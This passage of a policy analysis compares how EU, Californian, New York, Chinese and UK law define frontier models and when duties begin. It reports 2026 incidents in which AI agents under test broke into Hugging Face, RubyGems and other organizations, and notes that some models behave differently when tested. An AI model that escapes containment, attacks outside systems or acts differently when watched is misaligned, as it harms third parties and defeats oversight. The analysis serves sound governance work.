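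An expert who says 25% might have enough evidence that belief and plausibility are both 25%, or so little that belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. If these numbers described transformative AI, the strict rule would be worth adopting in the first case, because 25% is above the break-even probability of 4.8%. In the second case, 4.8% falls between belief and plausibility, so the calculation gives no answer. Lohn cautions that belief and plausibility don't always set limits on a probability, particularly when experts conflict. Still, a wide gap between them is a good reason to spend money on tests and reports before anything else.

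Governments should also consider who produced the estimate they use. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI attract investment partly because they concern a future too vague for anyone to check. This is a reason to discount the developers' own figures for *p*, though it applies less to forecasts with a date and a definition, such as OpenAI's target for March 2028.

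### When the trigger fails

A conditional rule costs less than a strict one if AI proves ordinary, but it may fail when people need it. Let *k* be the cost of testing, which society pays in either future. Let *d* be the chance that the duty takes effect in time if AI proves transformative, and *f* the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The rule pays when

*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fC* + *k*

With *C* = 1, *L* = 20 and *k* = 0.1, the result depends on the trigger:

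| Trigger | *d* | *f* | Conditional rule pays if *p* is above | It beats the strict rule if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 16.3% |
| Often too late | 40% | 10% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Cautious: the duty applies unless tests rule the capability out | 95% | 50% | 3.1% | 26.7% |

So even the choice of a conditional rule depends on the forecast. Such a rule is best for people who consider transformative AI unlikely but possible. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should prefer the strict rule in every row, because a missed alarm does so much more harm than a false one.

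Triggers may well be late. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) noted that attempts to set capability thresholds were at an early stage and that experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would be adequate. A year later, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, xAI was the only frontier company whose safety framework specified its tests, but it had not decided what scores would require a response. The Federation of American Scientists adds that some models behave differently when they are being tested, so a dangerous model might pass.

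In 2025 several developers reported early warnings, or said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. A law requiring positive proof would have done nothing in the unresolved cases, while the cautious trigger would have applied but produced many false alarms. As *f* rises, though, the conditional rule costs nearly as much as the strict one and appeals less to skeptics.

Officials may also never use their standby powers. A president or minister might hesitate to stop a leading company because of a disputed test, especially before an election. If officials would act only half the time, a *d* of 80% falls to 40%, and the fairly reliable trigger performs like the one that is often too late. A duty that starts automatically avoids this problem but leaves no room for the judgment that the RAND researchers want to preserve.

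Officials may also overuse the powers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that each advance in AI would bring demands for more control, until a response to one danger became a permanent expansion of government power. They recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. If the expected harm from abuse is 0.3 in either future, *k* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the break-even for a conditional rule with a fairly reliable trigger rises from 1.2% to 3.1%.

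That figure compares a standby power with having no power at all. This may be the wrong comparison, because if a legislature refuses to define an emergency power, the executive may improvise one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves predicted in May 2026 that governments that failed to prepare would be forced into extraordinary measures. The next month, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's models.

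## Which models and companies the rules cover

A duty that applies only once a model has a dangerous capability still needs a definition of the models or companies it binds. Drafters have based that definition on their guesses about where harm comes from, using what people use an AI system for, how much computing power went into its training, the developer's revenue and the system's influence on the public.

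### The definitions

The original part of the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by use. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields like hiring, education, credit and policing. A simple statistical program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, even though a far more capable model that nobody uses for a listed purpose is not. This part's drafters assumed that harm comes from decisions about individual people.

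Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That is hard to establish, so the Act presumes it for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII requires the Commission to weigh the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes a high impact from reach once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. That criterion comes from product law, where danger grows with the number of customers, and a model used only inside a laboratory would not meet it.

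California's SB 53 sets its line ten times higher. The California Department of Technology defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as whoever trains one. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's legislators assumed that danger comes from scale and that the developers most in need of control are rich. But they acknowledged in a finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

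An earlier version of the bill was easier to update. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law could keep up with the technology. In a later version, according to another Assembly analysis, the Department of Technology may only advise the legislature on changing which companies the law covers.

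New York first wrote its own test, then mostly adopted California's. As signed in December 2025, the RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. According to A&O Shearman, it also covered models made by distillation, which uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, with a cost threshold of only $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended law defines a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations and excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. The clause on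 distilled models appears to have been removed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has enacted no definition of a frontier model, and the executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark.

China's measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of computing power. They exclude companies that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public. Stricter duties apply to services able to shape public opinion or mobilize society. A modest chatbot with many readers can therefore face duties that do not apply to a much stronger model used only by engineers. The drafters saw the danger in what people read and what they might then do together.

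The UK has no AI-specific class of regulated models or companies. Its 2023 white paper describes AI by its adaptivity and autonomy, but leaves each existing regulator to deal with AI in its own field, on the assumption that the danger depends on where AI is used.

### How fast a compute line goes out of date

Defining covered models by the number of operations used to train them has practical advantages. By statute, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and prefer ones that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, provided that regulators update the threshold and use other measures alongside it.

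The number needs updating because developers keep getting more capability from each operation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations now, then after *t* years it takes

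10^26 / 6^*t*

If the training compute a model requires starts at 10^26 operations and falls sixfold each year, it will be about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 1.3 years.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025. By this estimate, a developer in early January 2027 could match a model that was exactly at the law's computing threshold that day, using about a tenth of the computing. The first review of the definition is due on 1 January 2027.

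Other estimates of efficiency gains are much lower. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months.

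| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Operations needed after two years for what now takes 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| Patel and Han | 1.9-fold | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |

Patel and Han's rate is probably too low for frontier models. Their largest training budget was 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's line, and they tested only the first stage of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. But the same effect limits how far anyone can extend the sixfold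 rate, because a developer that tries to reproduce an old capability with a hundredth of the computing benefits less from methods that work best at large scale. This should matter little for the 1.3-year figure, which covers only a tenfold drop, but it would weaken a five-year projection.

Even on the slow estimates, the threshold would be out of date within a few years, and in the developers' scenario AI would also be finding efficiency gains. If AI compressed two years of gains into one, efficiency would rise 36-fold a year and the tenfold drop would take less than eight months.

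### The models already below the line

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. So outsiders' overestimates, rather than sudden gains in efficiency, explain part of the surprise.

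Whether the laws cover these models depends on what computing each law counts. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting one long training process into stages. New York's wording, as IRMI reproduces it, also starts from the original run. The EU's count is cumulative too, and a recital in the AI Act also mentions the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't list.

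Anthropic's figure seems to match California's method of counting. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and all other later training. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" in California, however capable they are. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Mythos and Fable probably do. Anthropic would then be a frontier developer, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover many of its models.

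The EU's law probably covers more of these models than California's does. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold of 10^26 but is five times the EU's threshold of 10^25. But according to backslashN's quotation, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that means half or a twentieth. To cover a model below 10^25, the Commission would have to rely on the model's capabilities or designate it.

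Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. The small model may have most of the large one's abilities, but on a plain reading California's law counts only the 2 × 10^25. New York's lawmakers had written a clause for this case before they adopted California's definition. None of the three laws counts the computing a model uses after training, although reasoning models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer.

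Nesov's comments also show how hard it is for outsiders to check a developer's count. Nesov, a careful estimator, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's article, he concluded that several of them probably took less than a third of that. California also counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips handle 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, so a company that changes formats could cross the threshold without a matching gain in capability.

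Regulators could get an independent count from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have put obligations on these companies, but CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only model developers.

### Raising or lowering the number

The Reason Foundation likes SB 53 because it is narrow, but warns that a fixed computing threshold will miss models that are just as powerful but use less computing. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more and more developers over the threshold. Both can happen at once, in which case the rules cover routine models from companies with plenty of chips but miss dangerous ones from companies with efficient methods.

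*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed the fixed compute threshold of 10^25 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that these forecasts are too high, at least for companies as efficient as Anthropic, because the forecasters had to rely on public estimates of compute.

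Whether a legislature should raise or lower the computing threshold depends on what it fears. If it fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less computing to achieve. If the computing needed falls sixfold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 would reach 10^23 in less than four years, and 10^23 is roughly where the Commission's guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. If the legislature fears whatever the newest models can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning tested a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and found that it would catch only about 14 to 16 models a year. However, the most capable model may not be the one trained with the most computing, and companies rarely publish how much they used.

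California's statute directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests raising the threshold, but the legislature's finding about models behind the frontier is a reason not to raise it.

The same dispute arose in Washington over a draft bill written by Anthropic, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks objected in October 2026 that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team, who said the draft translated its policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Sacks has a point about the trend,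 since training at 10^25 operations will become cheap. But a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded most of the Claude models released that year. Anthropic knew this when it chose the lower threshold, and the public learned it seven weeks after Sacks objected.

### Tests, balance sheets and designation

A capability test measures the danger directly. A model that can break into well-defended networks falls under the law whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. But a developer can't run the test until the model exists, so it can't know in advance whether the law will apply. The tests are also getting worse at telling models apart, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the abilities that matter in AI research. Capability tests therefore work better for adding models that a simpler criterion missed than as the only definition of which models the law covers.

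An accountant can check company-level thresholds. They also suit the developers' scenario in one respect, because a company's whole research operation, with its agents and unreleased models, may be more dangerous than any single model. But revenue is a poor measure of that danger. A laboratory that is funded by investors and keeps its best model for its own research might have no revenue at all. In California it would become a frontier developer once it passed 10^26 operations, but without revenue it would not face the heavier duties. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a startup whose sales surged in January 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

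The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, has a better list of criteria. It includes revenue, training compute, annual spending of more than $500 million on AI research and development, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 AI staff. It also includes a requirement about the capability of the company's systems, which should exclude a large firm that does only ordinary machine learning. A laboratory without customers would meet several of these tests. A laboratory whose AI agents had replaced most of its researchers might fall below the staff threshold, so the spending test matters more.

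Cost thresholds for single models, which SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both used, fail in another way. As computing gets cheaper, a developer can use more operations each year to train a model before reaching a $100 million threshold, even as dangerous abilities come to require fewer operations.

Designation lets an official correct a formula's unforeseen mistakes. The EU lets the Commission do this and also amend the 10^25 threshold. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend it, so the drafters evidently foresaw the efficiency problem. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set compute thresholds from 2027, but SB 53 gives no agency that power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York gave a new state office the power to make rules. However, an agency ordinarily cannot replace a number fixed by statute.

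The drawback of designation is that officials can abuse their discretion. They could add a model because its developer competes with the president's friends, or leave a national champion's model off the list. Published criteria and the developer's right to contest a decision limit this. Officials also can't designate a model they don't know exists.

Newsom's administration now wants to go much further than SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and a state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The cap would depend on an activity rather than a model's size, which suits the developers' scenario better than any threshold set in operations. But the activity is hard to define. The announcement describes recursive self-improvement as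 an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Read literally, that description would exclude a company where agents do nine tenths of the work and a person approves the plan. A looser definition would include every software company whose engineers use AI to improve an AI product. A legislature could instead measure the share of a frontier developer's research that AI carries out, although OpenAI's own figures already give very different shares depending on whether hours or decisions are counted.

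### Which definitions hold up

Coverage in the developers' scenario and excess coverage in an ordinary one need separate answers, since a definition can do badly on both.

| Definition | Would it cover the strongest models in the developers' scenario? | What would it catch needlessly if AI proves ordinary? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, by use | Only if someone uses them for a listed purpose | Simple software in the listed fields |
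| EU, by systemic risk | Mostly, once they are on the market | Perhaps 100 to 300 models by the end of 2028, less any that developers successfully contest |
| California and New York | Only those above 10^26 operations | Little at first, then routine models as computing gets cheaper |
| China | Only if a company offers them to the public | Many small chatbots and image generators |
| UK | No | Nothing |

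The EU's definition of systemic risk is the strongest of these because the Commission can designate an efficient model based on its capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so the Commission may not be able to designate a model that a company keeps in-house.

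California's and New York's definitions cover today's leading developers largely because each of those companies has probably trained at least one very large model. The next competitor could start with published methods and distilled data and never come near 10^26. Lowering the threshold would be the easiest fix, and the strength of Sacks's objection to it depends on what the rules require above the threshold. If a company that crosses 10^25 only has to tell a regulator about the model and report its test results, a few hundred unnecessary reports a year are a small burden. Requiring a licence and a resident inspector in the same number of cases could do the damage he predicts.

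## Whether duties begin at development or at release

A company can meet every legal definition of a frontier developer and still have no duties for its newest model, because most duties begin only when it releases the model. This delay does little harm for most products; a prototype car, for example, endangers few people until dealers sell it. In the developers' scenario, though, the strongest models do much of their work inside the company before outsiders can buy them or even know they exist.

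*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in May 2026, gives some idea of how long models stay in-house before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. By early 2026, METR estimated that the best internal models were on average only about two months ahead of the best public ones. But even a short lead matters more as research speeds up. Some models also stay in-house longer than average. One of the unreleased Anthropic models that Kaplan described in December dated from August.

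Competition normally pushes developers to release a good model quickly, but they have most reason to hold one back when it looks dangerous. For that reason, OpenAI restricted Astra in August to research environments with higher security. This was a sensible precaution. If a law's duties begin at release, though, holding a model back also postpones those duties, so the models that most worry developers can go the longest without being covered.

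### Reasons to wait for release

Legislators still had good reasons to start duties at release. Universities and companies train many models that never become products, and a law that applied from the first experiment would burden them with a lot of paperwork. It would also hinder safety researchers, some of whom train small models to deceive so that they can study deception. A company might also run fewer tests for hacking abilities if each test exposed it to penalties.

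A release is also easy to observe because it is public and has a date, so officials can establish that a duty has begun without inspecting the company. Development has no equally clear moment. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and a growing number of employees used the model. Lawmakers who wanted duties to begin at first internal use would have to decide which version counted.

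The EU also had a constitutional reason, because it adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. In EU product law, placing a product on that market determines which company is responsible and which authorities supervise it. A model that an American company uses only in California isn't on the EU market in any ordinary sense.

This reasoning is most persuasive if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. It is less persuasive where testing can hurt outsiders, and other fields have rules for such testing. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that independent aviation accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified ones. EU law regulates trials of new drugs years before anyone can buy them.

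### Europe's market trigger

Under Article 2(1), the AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, and to those that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Placing on the market must be part of a commercial activity, but the company need not charge anyone. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act has no matching phrase for models, and the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

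Several provisions protect research and internal work:

- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.
- Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.
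- Under recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

Pistillo argues that these provisions often cover an unreleased model, although at first sight they seem to apply only once it goes on sale. A frontier developer rarely uses a bare model. It builds the model into a system with access to code and computing power, and if staff in the Union then use that system, the developer has arguably put it into service. Under another sentence of recital 97, a model that a company integrates into such a system should count as placed on the market, so in-house use would also trigger the duties on models. The Commission's guidelines lend some support to this reading, since their examples of placing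 on the market include a model that a company uses for internal processes.

The recital this argument relies on also contains the exception for purely internal processes, but that exception may cover fewer models as AI takes over research. A model that helps a few engineers tidy up code is hardly essential to anything the company sells. But if a model does most of the research behind the next commercial model, the company could not supply that product without it, and the exception arguably no longer applies. The Act's wording therefore fits the developers' scenario better than its drafters can have planned.

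Geography is a more serious obstacle, because a developer's own use of its system counts only in the Union, and the leading developers do most of their research in the United States. A company with an office in Dublin could keep its strongest system away from the staff there. The Act also covers a system abroad if people use its output in the Union, but the company decides what output it shares with its European office.

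Pistillo doubts that the Act's exemption for science fully exempts a model that does only AI research, because recital 25 separates scientific from product-oriented research and exempts product-oriented work only until the resulting system goes into service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means work in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific research, and finding a way to use AI chips more efficiently would be product-oriented research.

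Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful test for separating science from product development, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and is used for science. Purpose is a better test, and by that test an AI system built to produce next year's commercial model would probably not qualify as science. But a discovery about how networks learn can be pure science when it is made and part of the next product a few months later.

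The European Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's systemic-risk duties for a model under the EU AI Act run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Parts of the Act support this reading. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. But Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) suggests that a model still in development doesn't count as one.

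One way to reconcile these provisions is to hold a company responsible at release for how it developed the model. Under this reading, a developer that sells a model in June must have handled its risks properly since development began in January. But a developer that never sells the model is never held responsible, and this case matters most in the developers' scenario.

The Code of Practice adds the most for the period before release. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to assess a model's risks during development, and to keep developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories also report how they have used each model to develop or evaluate other models, which is close to what an official would want to know in the developers' scenario. However, the report is due when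 the model goes on the market, so it may describe research that finished months earlier. A voluntary code also cannot extend the law to a model that the Act excludes.

### The breaches of 2026

Several security incidents reported in 2026 involved AI agents that were not working for a customer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. In September researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, two months before the Hugging Face breach (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). Later that month Google disclosed a similar case involving three companies.

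International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident* reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. DIGITAL SME, which represents smaller European technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Küsters focused on the unreleased model and concluded that the incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

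If the duty to report arose only because a released model was involved, it depended on an incidental detail of how OpenAI set up its test. A breach by the unreleased model alone would have been at least as dangerous, but it would have been less clear whether the law required a report. In the developers' scenario, breaches would usually be of this kind, because a company would mostly test and use models stronger than any it sells.

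OpenAI's reporting has still been uneven. It notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the Act leaves unclear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. OpenAI did file a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, but the Commission would not disclose when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", so the date would show whether OpenAI had complied.

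### What the AI Office asked, and whether it could

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Soares reports that by late September it had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, asking how they secure their models, admit outside testers and monitor models after release. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the Act's panel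 of independent scientists that the first round of requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Lawyers disagree about whether the office may enforce the Act during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus and traces the difficulty to the Act's origins as product legislation. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, believes that the Commission has the legal powers it needs but that the office lacks resources and political backing.

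Scannell has the stronger argument about the exemption in Article 2(8), at least for a model that no one has released or put to work. The Commission's supporters could reply that tests in real-world conditions lose the exemption, and that Hugging Face counts as real-world conditions. But the Act defines such tests as ones that a company runs outside a laboratory to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI planned what happened at Hugging Face.

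A Commission official conceded anonymously to Euronews that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison with viruses undermines the position it is meant to support, because EU law imposes duties on laboratories before anything escapes. A laboratory that works with genetically modified micro-organisms must assess the risk and notify the authorities before it first uses its premises for that work. A duty that begins with the escape may still deter carelessness, since developers know they could face a penalty. But officials can't intervene before the escape, and whether the duty applies depends on where the victims are. If the agents had broken into a company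 with only American customers, the AI Office would have had no case under the official's reasoning, although the test would have been just as reckless.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January and could lead to fines. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources suggested a broader theory, that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

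This theory would do far more than the official's, because it concerns what a developer does before anything escapes. It also relies on the reading of the Act that Scannell rejects, so a court may have to settle it. If the Commission wins, companies that sell models in Europe would have to manage risks from the start of training, or close to it. If it loses, the ruling would confirm that the research exemption covers the most dangerous tests companies run. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the EU's rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She can be right only if the Commission's interpretation holds. Around the same time, the scientific panel told her that many incidents might be going unreported.

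### The same facts elsewhere

In California, a developer's duties can begin before its model reaches the market. SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another schedule that it chooses. The law took effect in January 2026, so these duties already applied when the breaches occurred, provided that the models were above the compute threshold.

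However, the breaches may not have required an incident report in California. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that covers an agent that escaped from a test of its hacking skills. The separate duty to publish a report on each new model still starts when the developer makes it available to others.

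New York's amended RAISE Act should treat internal use in much the same way, but it was not yet in force when these incidents occurred.

If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer, China's 2023 generative AI measures would not have applied to the tests, because internal tests are not a service offered to the public. The Chinese framework that warns of AI seizing control from humans is guidance, so it would not have required the developer to do anything.

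British regulators would have had just as little to act on, since none of them is responsible for AI research. If the agents had exposed personal data, the Information Commissioner could investigate after the breach. The AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model, but only with the developer's consent.

| Law | When duties begin | Unreleased model in an internal test | Unreleased model doing research in-house |
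|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When a model goes on the Union market; earlier on the Commission's reading | Disputed, with the text against coverage | Disputed, with a better case for coverage if staff in the Union use it |
| California's SB 53 | From training for the safety framework; at release for reports on new models | Probably covered above 10^26 operations | Covered above 10^26 operations |
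| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
| China's 2023 measures | When a company offers a service to the public | Not covered | Not covered |
| UK | When someone uses AI in a regulated sector | Not covered | Not covered |

Ordinary laws against hacking apply whether or not a model has been released. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, Bot Mutiny reports, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such laws are a useful backstop, but they apply only after a break-in, and many require proof that someone intended it. Liability for defective products has a similar weakness. Gori told Soares that under the EU's directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. That defense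 fits the case of an escaped agent fairly well, unless courts also consider what the company did to contain it.

### Starting the duty earlier

In the developers' scenario, duties triggered by sale or public release would not work. They would never apply to models that a company never sells or releases, and they would apply to other models only after months in which those models may already have broken into outside systems or helped to build their successors. Duties triggered by effects on outsiders would also fail, because they would apply only once the harm had begun.

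Internal use is a much better starting point, since it covers the models that would be doing the research. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and companies test a model before giving it real work. If lawyers read "internal use" as everyday use by staff, a duty that began with internal use would have started too late to cover that attack, the best-documented accident so far. California avoids part of this problem by requiring developers to have a safety framework once they have begun to train a frontier model. The clause on internal use would still be clearer if it mentioned testing.

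The start of training is early enough for every case and easier to establish than the first internal use. A developer plans a frontier training run long in advance, reserves the chips and knows roughly how many operations it will take. Article 52 of the AI Act is already based on that assumption. At that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a regulator can reasonably demand little more than a notice and a plan for containing the model. The assessment of its abilities has to come later, but should be complete before the developer gives the model tools and a possible route to the internet.

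Such a rule need not burden ordinary research. Universities rarely train models near the systemic-risk threshold, and the small models that safety researchers teach to deceive are far below it. If AI turns out not to be transformative, only a handful of companies will have written unnecessary reports. California also exempts the summaries on internal use from its public records law, so developers can submit them without revealing their methods to competitors. A more serious worry is that companies would run fewer dangerous tests. Legislators could reduce that risk by penalizing companies for hiding a failed test or containing it badly, but not for the failure itself.

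Officials would still find it hard to tell whether a developer had complied. Outside researchers uncovered the RubyGems attack, and the public knows of several others only because companies disclosed them. Duties that begin at release avoid this difficulty because they don't cover the period before release, when it arises. Duties that begin earlier need some way of checking compliance, such as protection for whistleblowers or records from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Without one, California's rules on internal use could cover the right models, and the state could still learn only what developers choose to disclose.

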